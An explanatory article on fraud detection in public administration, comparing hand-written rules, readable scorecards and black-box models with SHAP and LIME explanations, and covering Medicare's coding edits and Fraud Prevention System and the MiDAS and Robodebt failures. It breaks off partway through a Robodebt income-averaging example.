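# Rule-based and black-box fraud detection in public administration: transparency and predictive power

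## How rules, readable models and black boxes flag a case and explain the flag

Public bodies pay far more benefits, tax refunds and invoices than their staff can check by hand. A benefits agency with 100,000 running claims might have enough investigators to check 1,000 a year. Many agencies leave much of the choice of which claims to check to software that goes through every claim and flags some of them. A flag is a signal that a person should check the case, not yet a finding of fraud. It still causes the claimant worry and takes time and paperwork to deal with, and most people who receive one will want to know why.

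The software comes in three designs. A rule base is a set of if-then conditions written by people, and each condition flags the claims that meet it. A readable model is one that an algorithm derives from the records of past checks and whose whole calculation a person can inspect. A black box is a model whose calculation outsiders cannot follow, either because it is too complex to understand or because its owner keeps it secret (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*). Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, make nearly the same distinctions and call the designs hand-coded, glass-box and black-box.

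Whether black boxes predict fraud better than rules or readable models is an empirical question. People often expect them to predict better but to be harder to explain, while some researchers hold that readable models are just as accurate as black boxes.

The differences are easier to see in an invented example. Anna K. receives a housing allowance and has declared that she earns €900 a month from a single employer, but the payroll register shows an average of €1,350 a month from March to May. The agency last reviewed her claim 26 months ago. She moved five months ago and changed her bank account in April.

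### A rule with a stored explanation

In a well-kept rule base, the entry that catches Anna K. might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E-07 |
| Legal basis | Housing Allowance Act, section 12(2): claimants must report a rise in earnings within one month |
| Conditions | Registered earnings exceed declared earnings by more than 20%, AND the gap has lasted three months in a row, AND the file holds no report of a change |
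| Action | Flag for an earnings check |
| Explanation template | You declared earnings of [declared] a month. Your employer reported an average of [registered] a month for [period]. [Legal basis] requires you to report a rise within one month, and we have no report on file. |

Her registered earnings are 50% above the declared ones, the gap has lasted three months, and her file holds no report of a change. All three conditions hold. The software fills in the blanks and adds a standard ending:

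> You declared earnings of €900 a month. Your employer reported an average of €1,350 a month for March to May. Section 12(2) of the Housing Allowance Act requires you to report a rise within one month, and we have no report on file. Please send us your payslips for these months, and tell us if your employer's figures are wrong. We have not made a decision about your claim.

This is a stored explanation: somebody wrote the text before Anna K. ever applied, and only the facts are hers. Kingston (2018), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation*, describes the general property, which is that a rule-based system can explain a result by listing the rules that fired, the information that triggered them and their conclusions. Anna K. can dispute the payroll figure or, if she did report the rise, send a copy of her report, and an official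 can repeat the test with a pencil. (One rule is easy, of course. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what anybody can hold in mind, even if each of them is plain.)

### The same claim with a scorecard and with boosted trees

To build a scorecard, the agency collects the records of, say, 20,000 past checks and runs a logistic regression. This standard statistical method gives each fact about a claim a weight, choosing the weights so that their sum predicts the outcomes as well as possible. Rounding turns the weights into points:

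| Fact about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Registered earnings more than 20% above declared | +30 |
| No review for over 24 months | +12 |
| New bank account in the past year | +8 |
| Less than six months at the address | +6 |
| Single employer | −10 |
| **Anna K.'s total (flag at 45 or more)** | **46** |

On this invented card, a claim with zero points has a 1% chance that a check will find an overpayment, and every 10 points double the odds. Anna K.'s 46 points multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 2^4.6, or about 24, which gives a chance of about 20%. Anyone with the card can repeat this calculation and see that with her old bank account she would have had 38 points and no flag.

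That last observation is uncomfortable, because no law forbids changing banks. Rule E-07 refers to a duty she may have neglected. The 8 points for the bank account are just as readable, but they reflect only that, among the people the agency happened to check, those with new accounts had more often received too much. Real systems of this kind also exist outside fraud control. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, a logistic regression that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 and whose weights auditors can inspect. Short decision trees are also readable, as are explainable boosting machines, which add up one curve per variable and sometimes a few curves for pairs of variables.

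Boosted trees combine several hundred small decision trees, each new one grown to correct the errors of those before it. A single tree is easy to read, but no reader can keep track of how 500 of them combine. The effect of a new bank account, for example, may depend on the address, which matters only at certain earnings. Suppose the trees put Anna K.'s chance of an overpayment at 31%, against an average of 6% for a comparison set of claims. That number does not give the agency a reason to include in the letter.

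Post-hoc explanation methods try to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best known, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they treat any explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right. SHAP divides the difference between 31% and 6% among the variables. It imagines them joining the calculation one at a time, with values from the comparison claims standing in for those still absent, and credits each variable with its average effect over all possible orders of joining. For Anna K. the result might be +14 percentage points for the earnings gap, +5 for the time since the last review, +4 for the address, +3 for the bank account and −1 for everything else. The contributions φ always add up:

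φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = (score of this claim) − (average score of the comparison claims)

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) presented LIME, which approximates the black box with a simple linear formula for claims close to the one being explained. LIME generates thousands of slightly altered copies of the claim, scores each copy with the black box, and fits the formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only for claims close to hers.

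These figures can change even when the prediction does not. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest (another sum of many trees) on US census data, then kept the model fixed while replacing exact ages with the midpoints of age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people in the test. For 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same but the SHAP figure for age shifted by more than random noise would normally produce. LIME's figures were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when Patel reran it. The ranking of the variables barely changed, though, so a letter naming only the main reasons would mostly have stayed the same. Different methods can also contradict each other about the same prediction, and 84% of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem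 in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had encountered this in their daily work.

TreeSHAP, a variant of SHAP, solves some of these problems. It computes the contributions exactly, so they don't vary randomly between runs, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes it as close to the default for fraud models built from boosted trees. Correlated variables still distort how the contributions are split (people who move house often change banks), and *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) acknowledges that a SHAP figure doesn't establish that the variable caused anything.

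An agency can also combine the two kinds of explanation by writing a sentence in advance for every variable and using SHAP to choose which three to print. The letter then looks just like one from a rule base, but the choice of sentences is based on an estimate of how much each variable contributed to the model's output.

### What a trace leaves out

Stored explanations can also leave out the reason for a rule. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, chained together hand-written rules to advise physicians on antibiotics. When a physician typed WHY, it displayed the current rule and its goal. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to turn the rules into teaching material and found that they lacked the most instructive part, the reasons behind them. For example, one rule barred tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing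 bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The rule base didn't include this reason, since the program could apply the rule without it. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) described the same gap in a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program's trace showed that high blood calcium had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it did not explain that calcium and digitalis both push the heart towards a dangerous rhythm. Swartout compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there.

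Swartout also saw a danger in prepared text, then called canned text, because people can change the program and the text separately. If the agency drops the third condition of rule E-07, the rule will also flag people who did report a change. Unless someone edits the template too, those people will read that the agency has no report on file when it has one. Text that the computer generates from the rule itself avoids this problem, but it tends to read like code.

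Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, in which a program writer built the dosing program from medical facts and general principles of treatment and recorded each step, so that the system could answer WHY with the causal argument. A rule base for benefits can borrow the idea with little effort by adding a field for the reason behind each rule. The legal basis of E-07 already explains the duty to report, but not the 20%, the three months, or the assumption that a gap of that size usually means an unreported raise rather than a holiday bonus.

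Even a full record of the reasons for a rule would not show that the rule is sound. In the 1970s, Clancey and colleagues thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey instead called such texts design rationales, which help people interpret or improve the rule later but do not prove it right. Showing that E-07 is sound would require counting how many of its flags turn out to be real overpayments.

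### Four kinds of transparency

An agency that calls its system transparent can mean at least four things: that a competent person with access could follow the system's logic, that the agency has published that logic, that it tells claimants why the system flagged their cases, or that it shows evidence that the system works.

A system can have any of these without the others. If Anna K.'s scorecard is kept in a locked drawer, the statistician can read it but she cannot. Publishing the 500 trees on a website would not make them readable. Rystrøm and colleagues make a related distinction between transparency, which lets the public and its representatives inspect how an authority decides, and explainability, which lets the affected person contest the result. European law attaches different duties to the two. In practice, they affect each other. Kingston notes that someone who collects enough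 full explanations can reconstruct the rules behind them, so an agency that wants to keep its logic secret has a motive to keep its letters vague.

People who can read a system's rules easily forget to ask for evidence of their effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. Its wording is clear, but it may disadvantage women on maternity leave. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a London medical school that in the 1970s and 1980s screened applicants with a computer program that marked down women and ethnic minorities, whom it identified by surname and place of birth. Finding such effects requires data on whom the system selects and what happens to them.

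### Counting hits

If 2% of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent (the base rate), there are 2,000 fraudulent claims and 98,000 honest ones. A test that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims (its recall) and 5% of the honest ones produces 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones. The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 1,800 out of 6,700, or 27%, so nearly three out of four flagged people have done nothing wrong.

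In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of honest claims wrongly flagged,

hit rate = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

The same test would have a hit rate of 67% in a population with 10% fraud. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, and overall accuracy is even less informative. The test above classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, while a system that never flags anybody would classify 98% correctly.

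If the agency can investigate only 1,000 of the 6,700 flagged claims, the hit rate that matters is the one among the 1,000 highest-ranked claims. Recall can't exceed 50% at this capacity, however good the system is. A scorecard or a set of trees ranks the claims automatically. A plain rule base only sorts claims into flagged and not flagged, so the agency has to rank the flags some other way, for instance by how often each rule has been right before.

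Researchers usually compare models by a different number, the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random bad case above a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC can mislead badly here because it depends on the entire ranking, including the 99,000 claims that won't be checked. For example, a model that put 500 frauds in its top 1,000 and scattered the other 1,500 at random over the rest would have an AUC of only about 0.62. A model that scattered all 2,000 frauds at random over its top 20,000 would have an AUC of 0.91. But an agency with 1,000 checks would find 500 frauds with the first model and about 100 with the second.

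### The claims nobody checked

The arithmetic above assumed that someone knows which claims are fraudulent, but an agency knows this only for the claims it has checked, and it chose those for a reason. This problem is called selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. The standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, is bail. Once a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether that defendant would have appeared in court. A closely related problem in medicine has been known since the 1980s as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises because doctors send only some patients for the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare and financial auditing among the affected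 fields.

At Anna K.'s agency, past decisions about whom to check distort both the scorecard and its evaluation. If caseworkers checked people who had just moved only when something else in the file looked odd, fraud will be more common among the movers they checked than among movers in general, and the scorecard will give a new address too many points. Types of fraud that caseworkers never looked for will hardly appear in the records. An agency that checks every claim it flags can compute the hit rate but not the recall, because any fraud it missed is among the claims it didn't check. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

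A random control sample shows what an agency would find by checking claims without any system. The agency selects some claims by lot and checks them exactly as it checks the flagged ones. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 claims should contain about 20 frauds, but chance could easily make it 11 or 29, and about 980 honest people have to undergo a check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) takes such a sample every year to estimate its losses. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), a specialist team reviewed 13,043 randomly selected claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, and the sample, unlike figures from investigations, covers undetected cases as well as detected ones.

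### Error and fraud

Such a check first finds an overpayment, which is money that was not due. Fraud also requires intent. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) sorts overpayments into three groups. In official error, the department itself made the mistake or failed to act. In claimant error, the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, but there is no sign of intent. In fraud, the claimant was also in a position to understand the effect on the benefit, and there is evidence or at least suspicion of intent. The department estimates that official error accounted for 0.4% of spending in the year to 2026, claimant error for 0.6% and fraud for 2.2%.

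DWP stresses that the 2.2% includes suspected fraud that has not been proven. When a claimant doesn't send the requested evidence and the claim ends, the department assumes fraud, subject to a later review. It recently began to remove that assumption for Universal Credit claimants who return and supply the evidence. This change alone reduced the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million.

Anna K.'s case could fall into any of the three groups, or none. She may have hidden a raise, misunderstood the form, or sent a report that the agency hasn't opened. Or the employer may have mistyped the payroll figure, in which case there was no overpayment. Neither rule E-07 nor the trees can distinguish these explanations, because both rely on a mismatch in the records.

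What counts as a good hit rate also depends on whether a hit means any overpayment or only fraud. DWP estimates that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, so if any overpayment counted, selecting claims at random would give a hit rate of about 21%, and a rate of 27% would be only slightly better. If only fraud counted and 2% of claims were fraudulent, 27% would be more than thirteen times the rate from random selection.

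### Rules and scores together

Most working systems combine designs. An early hybrid, Kingston's X-MATE of 1991, assessed mortgage applications with hand-written rules. Each rule assigned a level of risk (poor budgeting, a likely fall in income, or deliberate fraud), and the system added up the risks as a scorecard does. Kingston reports that it identified 95% of defaulters without a false alarm. But the test had only 50 cases, all from a lender's bad-debts department, and the threshold was tuned to avoid false alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on ordinary applicants.

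*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes modern fraud detection in card payments as a machine-learning model followed by rules. The model scores a transaction, and the rules use the score and other facts to determine whether it is accepted, declined or sent to an analyst. If a transaction triggers several rules, the one with the highest priority applies. Rules become less effective as fraudsters adapt, and they accumulate. For two clients, Aparício and colleagues could maintain the whole system's performance with about half of the rules in one case and a fifth in the other.

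A benefits agency that worked this way might flag Anna K. because her registered earnings exceed her declared earnings and the model's score is above 30%. This rule is short and anyone can read it. The agency can show her a payroll record for the first condition and a SHAP estimate for the second.

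## Medicare: a published rule base beside a predictive system

Medicare, the public health insurance for about 68 million elderly and disabled Americans, receives more than a billion claims a year from doctors, hospitals and equipment suppliers. Private contractors process the claims for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme. By law, they must pay any claim without defects within 30 days. *Medicare* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that reviewers read the medical records behind fewer than 1% of claims. Software does the rest of the checking. It uses a very large published rule base to reject individual items before Medicare pays for them, and a separate set of models to search for providers whose billing suggests fraud. Outsiders know these models only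 in outline.

### Millions of published rules

The rule base is the National Correct Coding Initiative, which CMS introduced in 1996. Providers bill with a standard code for each procedure or item. The rules, called edits, check the codes and quantities on each claim. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts the number of edits at more than 4.5 million. A code-pair edit lists two procedures that a provider should not bill for the same patient on the same day. A unit limit (officially a "medically unlikely edit") caps the daily quantity of one service, so it would block a claim for trimming 13 toenails, for example. An add-on edit rejects a supplementary procedure when the main procedure is missing from the claim.

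An edit is an if-then rule that goes further than a flag by automatically refusing payment for an item. Nobody reviews the case unless the provider objects. The provider loses that payment but faces no accusation, because CMS treats the refusal as a coding matter.

According to CMS's *Introduction for Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Policy Manual* (2026), the agency bases the edits on the official codebook, its own payment policies, medical societies' guidelines and ordinary clinical practice. It publishes a revised set every quarter. Before adding edits, it usually asks the American Medical Association and the specialist societies for comments, though it sometimes goes ahead without waiting for them. Anyone can write in to challenge an edit or propose a different unit limit.

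CMS also gives its contractors a manual of prepared paragraphs explaining the edits. In the parallel rule base for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, CMS gives every code pair and unit limit an identification number that links it to one of these paragraphs. CMS thus maintains, for millions of rules, the kind of reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's few hundred. However, the paragraphs are fairly general, and many edits can share the same rationale.

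### A rhythm strip, from claim to appeal

MedPAC's example of a code-pair edit involves a full 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) and a rhythm strip, a shorter recording of the heartbeat. The strip is part of the 12-lead ECG, so if a cardiologist billed for both on the same claim, paying for both would mean paying for the strip twice.

The contractor's software first checks that the claim is complete, that the patient is enrolled in Medicare and that the claim is not a duplicate. It then compares each code with the others on the claim and with earlier claims by the same provider for the same patient and date, so it would still catch the strip if the cardiologist billed it separately a week later. The software finds the pair, pays for the ECG and denies the strip.

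The notices use standard codes and messages, which CMS last revised in *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026). The cardiologist receives reason code 236, which means that the procedure is incompatible with another on the same day under the Coding Initiative. The patient's Medicare statement carries message 16.8. The cardiologist may not bill the patient for the strip instead.

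An indicator attached to the pair determines what an appeal can achieve. If it is 0, no circumstances justify paying the same provider for both procedures on the same day. If it is 1, the reviewer must determine whether the cardiologist used a wrong code, performed an unnecessary service or merely forgot a modifier. A modifier is a two-character suffix that can mark two services as separate, so a cardiologist who took the strip at a second visit that evening could argue that one applied. If the reviewer still finds the coding wrong, the decision must repeat the standard message and add the fuller paragraph from the contractors' manual.

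The provider therefore receives the fuller explanation only after appealing. The first notice contains little more than a number, but a billing clerk can use that number to look up the rule and the reason for it in public tables and manuals.

Unit limits work similarly, with reason code 151 and message 15.6. CMS also records how firm each limit is. A provider can bill only one unit a day of "ventilation assist and management . . . initial day", because a patient can have only one initial day on a given date. The contractor that hears the first appeal cannot pay for a second unit, although independent reviewers at the next level are not bound by CMS guidance in the same way. Other limits rest on clinical benchmarks, and the contractor may pay for units above these limits if the records show that the provider delivered them, coded them correctly and had a medical reason for them.

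CMS publishes most of the unit limits but keeps some confidential, probably to prevent gaming. It sets limits high enough to allow for ordinary medical practice in most settings. If the limit for a test were ten a day and patients usually needed two, a dishonest laboratory that knew the limit could bill for ten every time without a denial. Keeping the ventilator limit secret would be pointless, because anyone can work it out from the name of the code. Secrecy also disadvantages honest providers, who learn from a denial that the quantity was too high but not what quantity would have been accepted.

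### How CMS counts the savings

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) gives a separate figure for each type of edit:

| Control | Estimated savings, fiscal year 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Code-pair edits | 151.1 |
| Unit limits | 489.9 |
| Add-on edits | 15.5 |
| Automatic edits in the Fraud Prevention System | 207.0 |
| Revocations (expelling providers from Medicare) | 12,213.9 |
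| All Medicare integrity work, including controls not listed here | 26,327.1 |

The three types of Coding Initiative edit together saved about $657 million, or 2.5% of the total.

CMS calculates these figures in three steps. It finds the denials for which the edit was the main reason, prices them, and subtracts whatever it later paid for the same service. If the rhythm strip would have cost $15, CMS takes off the patient's 20% share, leaving $12, and then 2% for a general budget cut, leaving $11.76. A second denial of the same strip adds nothing to the saving. If the cardiologist wins the appeal or resubmits the claim correctly, the saving shrinks or disappears.

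This accounting is careful, but it counts a legitimate service as a saving whenever the provider decides that $15 isn't worth an appeal. It also misses claims that providers never submit because their billing staff have read the tables. CMS acknowledges that such deterrent effects are hard to quantify. Most of the savings have no established connection with fraud.

Unlike the figure for edits, the figure for revocations is largely a projection of what Medicare would have paid the expelled providers if they had stayed, and one scheme involving urinary catheters accounts for most of it. The table therefore can't show that expelling providers works nineteen times as well as the edits. For fiscal year 2025, CMS (2026) reported total savings of $41.9 billion, 68% of it from "cost avoidance", a category that combines automatic denials with revocations.

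### What the Fraud Prevention System looks for

For decades Medicare mostly paid claims first and pursued suspicious providers later, a practice known as "pay and chase". In 2010 Congress required the health department to use predictive modelling, and CMS began running the Fraud Prevention System (FPS) in July 2011, according to a 2012 GAO report.

Despite its reputation as a predictive system, FPS contains four types of model:

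| Type | What it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Billing that meets a written condition | A stolen provider number, or more than 24 hours of care in one day |
| Anomaly | Billing far outside a baseline | A sudden jump in claims for one item |
| Predictive | Billing that resembles past fraud cases | A provider whose pattern of claims matches those of known offenders |
| Network | Suspicious links between providers | A doctor and a supplier who may be colluding over referrals |

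In 2014 the system had 74 models, and only eight of the 39 that CMS had added in the past year were predictive, according to Route Fifty (2014), a news site for government officials. By 2025 it had hundreds of models, according to *Crushing Fraud*, CMS's annual report for that year. A rule about a 24-hour day is as easy to read as any edit, but a provider without access to the models still faces a black box because they are secret.

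FPS also has its own edits, which account for the $207 million in the table above. They deny claims that break Medicare's payment rules, as the Coding Initiative does. GAO points out that these edits do not use the likelihood of fraud, so the $207 million is not evidence for the value of prediction.

The models produce leads by flagging providers rather than claims. FPS gives each provider a risk score based on billing patterns and ranks the leads for the regional contractors that investigate fraud. These contractors told GAO that the scores help them decide which leads to investigate first. When they receive a complaint from another source, they check whether any FPS model has also flagged the provider. The models should also help them identify the evidence they need, such as medical records or interviews with patients.

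An investigator then has to establish what the pattern means. Medical coders and health professionals help build the models because, for example, a seasonal illness can produce the same jump in billing as fraud. CMS officials say they have no authority to deny an individual claim based on data analytics alone. They can suspend a provider's payments during an investigation, demand records before paying, or expel the provider, but each of these actions requires someone to build a case from the score.

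### Two sets of auditors on the leads and the savings

CMS credited FPS with identifying or preventing $820 million in improper payments in its first three years, according to Health Data Management's *Updated Procedures Needed for Medicare Fraud Prevention System*. "Identifying" is a broad term, and CMS also calculated a narrower figure, which its *Fraud Prevention System* defines as money already returned or likely to return to the Treasury.

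HHS OIG, the health department's Office of Inspector General, certified the actual and projected savings for each of the three years. But it also found that CMS might not be able to trace savings to the models that produced them. Health Data Management's *OIG* quotes the auditors as concluding that, without that link, the department could not accurately evaluate any single model.

GAO found that 22% of the contractors' fraud investigations in fiscal year 2016 came from FPS leads. Investigations that FPS had started or supported that year led to payment suspensions for 90 providers, which saved an estimated $6.7 million. Route Fifty's *CMS fraud prevention system stops billions in improper payments* (2017) summarised GAO's conclusion that FPS was effective in alerting investigators, but that CMS needed more data to show whether FPS made investigations faster.

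The newest figures cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024, when about 40% of the contractors' cases involved FPS. CMS linked the system to 423 of 1,160 payment suspensions and to 328 of the 709 referrals that law enforcement accepted. CMS estimated that all the fraud cases prevented $11.9 billion in payments, of which $2.06 billion (17%) was linked to FPS. That share looks low mainly because the total includes about $7 billion from 2024 revocations that were not linked to FPS, most of them in the catheter case. Without that $7 billion, the share would be about 42%, close to FPS's share of cases.

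CMS counts a case as linked to FPS if FPS information went into developing the lead, even if it made no real difference to the investigation. CMS doesn't record which source mattered most, and GAO did not independently check the savings estimates. The figures also leave out the leads that contractors dismissed, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from them.

CMS has made progress on the Inspector General's main complaint. It now tracks leads and the resulting actions for each FPS model and uses the data to revise or retire models. But the figures that CMS and GAO have published combine all four model types, so they do not show whether the predictive models find more fraud than the rules. The closest comparison is a remark in CMS's 2014 report, quoted by Route Fifty, that one predictive model often does as much as several of the others. Even if true, this is weak evidence about how the two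 methods compare, because one rule may only search for a list of stolen numbers.

Recall is also unknown because, according to GAO, no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare exists. CMS estimates improper payments from a random sample of claims each year, but the sample does not measure intent. For fiscal year 2025, CMS estimated that 6.55% of traditional Medicare spending, or $28.8 billion, was improper. Most of these errors were missing or insufficient documents.

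### A contest for explainable models

In August 2025 CMS invited companies and universities to propose explainable machine-learning methods for finding suspicious claims, in a contest called the Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS launches ‘chili cook-off’ AI competition to tackle Medicare fraud*, CMS reasoned that a pattern alone does not establish fraud, so people need to understand what lies behind it.

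CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026) reports 259 entries. Rules were the most common explanation method, used in 53% of entries, followed by SHAP or LIME in 50%. Many teams combined several methods. Ten finalists then tested their methods on real claims from 2022 to 2024 for a random 5% of Medicare patients. Some used large language models to put the results into words.

The consulting firm Milliman won. Its model looks for unusual providers without learning from past fraud cases, and gives each a risk score with data explaining every component. Milliman calls this a "glass box", in contrast to models that output a single indivisible score. SHAP also splits a score into parts, but it doesn't make a black box readable. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*, CMS plans to use the model to direct investigators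 to high-risk claims and reduce false alarms.

It is not yet clear whether it will do so. Milliman found that the most anomalous 0.5% of providers had received $870 million in the sample, and multiplied by 20 to get a "potential financial exposure" of $17.4 billion for the whole programme. This is the total paid to providers with unusual billing, some of whom may simply treat unusual patients. Milliman also reports that the model picked out providers already under investigation by the Justice Department, but its summary doesn't give the number. In the first round, judges scored entries on five equally weighted criteria, which included explainability but not the hit rate. The contest therefore showed that many firms are willing to build explainable models, but it did not test whether such models find less fraud than opaque ones.

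### What rules can stop before payment

The edits have several advantages over the models for controlling payments. They are cheap to apply. CMS's *Crushing Fraud* (2025) reports that automated edits denied more than 800,000 items worth over $141 million in the first eight months of 2025, or about $175 each, and no agency could afford to investigate each one. The edits also work before the money is paid, which matters because providers may have spent it or vanished by the time an auditor arrives. And a provider can contest a denial by pointing to a code, a modifier or a medical record, whereas a risk score is much harder to contest.

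These advantages depend on the rule accurately stating what Medicare will pay for. The rhythm strip suits automation because the codes alone are almost enough to decide the claim. A mismatch between two databases, like the one behind rule E-07, is much less conclusive.

The edits also catch only billing patterns that someone has already described. CMS concedes in its policy manual that the edits don't cover every way of splitting one service into several bills. More seriously, a fraudster who follows the published tables can submit correctly coded claims for care that never took place. If the cardiologist bills only for the 12-lead ECG and never performs it, the code-pair edit won't flag the claim.

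The catheter case shows how expensive this gap can be. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. The people behind the scheme had bought companies that were already enrolled in Medicare. CMS suspended payments to the suppliers and says it stopped more than 99% of the money. But the claims software still processes suspended providers' claims as usual, and GAO found that these appear as approved to the supplementary insurers that cover patients' share of the cost. Some of those insurers paid. The fraud was visible in the sudden, enormous volume of claims, which an edit cannot detect when it only compares codes for one patient on one day.

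A written rule comparing each supplier's billing this month with last month's would probably have flagged the scheme without a complex model. The Coding Initiative missed it because its edits test claims rather than suppliers. Since 2023 FPS and some contractors have run their analyses earlier in claims processing to detect such spikes before Medicare pays.

Models can also provide a basis for new rules. In its call for entries to the 2025 contest, CMS asked for anomalies that it could translate into "novel indicators of fraud". When CMS finds a weakness, it considers whether an automatic edit, a model or better guidance for providers would address it best. An edit is suitable only if the pattern itself breaks a payment rule, as billing a second "initial day" on a ventilator does. A supplier whose billing has increased tenfold may not have broken any rule, so someone still has to check whether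 the catheters were delivered.

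## Michigan, Australia and Dutch student grants: readable rules that accused the wrong people

A Medicare edit blocks payment for one item, and the provider can look up the rule. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used equally simple rules to accuse people of fraud, demand money back or send inspectors to their homes. In Michigan, a conflict between two records could count as fraud. In Australia, officials assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. In the Netherlands, students got a higher risk score for being young, attending a vocational college and living near their parents. All three governments later promised compensation to thousands of people.

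### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. From October 2013, the system both found and decided fraud cases. It also went back through six years of old claims, so some cases dated from 2007.

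In a hypothetical case, a man claimed benefits for a few months in 2009, and his former employer reported a last payday two weeks later than the one he gave. In 2014 MiDAS finds the conflict between the two records and sends him a questionnaire asking him to explain the difference and say whether he meant to mislead the agency. He found work years ago and never sees the questionnaire, and the system treats his silence as grounds for a fraud finding. If the agency overpaid him by $700, it can demand up to $3,500, the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that sum, without any official having read his file.

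Rule E-07 compared records in much the same way, but it only led to a letter asking Anna K. for her payslips. MiDAS made a finding about intent directly from the mismatch. Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency also took money from people's paychecks and tax refunds.

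MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state re-examined some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93%, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people while MiDAS ran without human backup.

Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other findings. By May 2017 the agency had confirmed 52.5% of those it had reviewed that year and reversed the rest, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviews therefore confirmed fraud in about 7% of the findings MiDAS made alone and a little over half of those involving staff. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. A reversal also doesn't prove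 that the claimant received the right amount, since some claimants may have been overpaid by mistake.

Two lawsuits followed. One ended in an agreement that a lawyer in the case expected to reverse fraud findings against more than 35,000 people. The other, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had first estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people, but the Michigan Supreme Court had limited whom the lawyers could represent (MIRS, 2024, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*). Those who qualified were to get back more than they had lost. The state has also set out to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

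### Australia's 26 equal fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as 2010. Benefit recipients declare their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. For many people, the scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and based a debt on the difference between this average and what they had declared, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

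Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 without losing anything, and every further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. A woman works for the first half of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the second half. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
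|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

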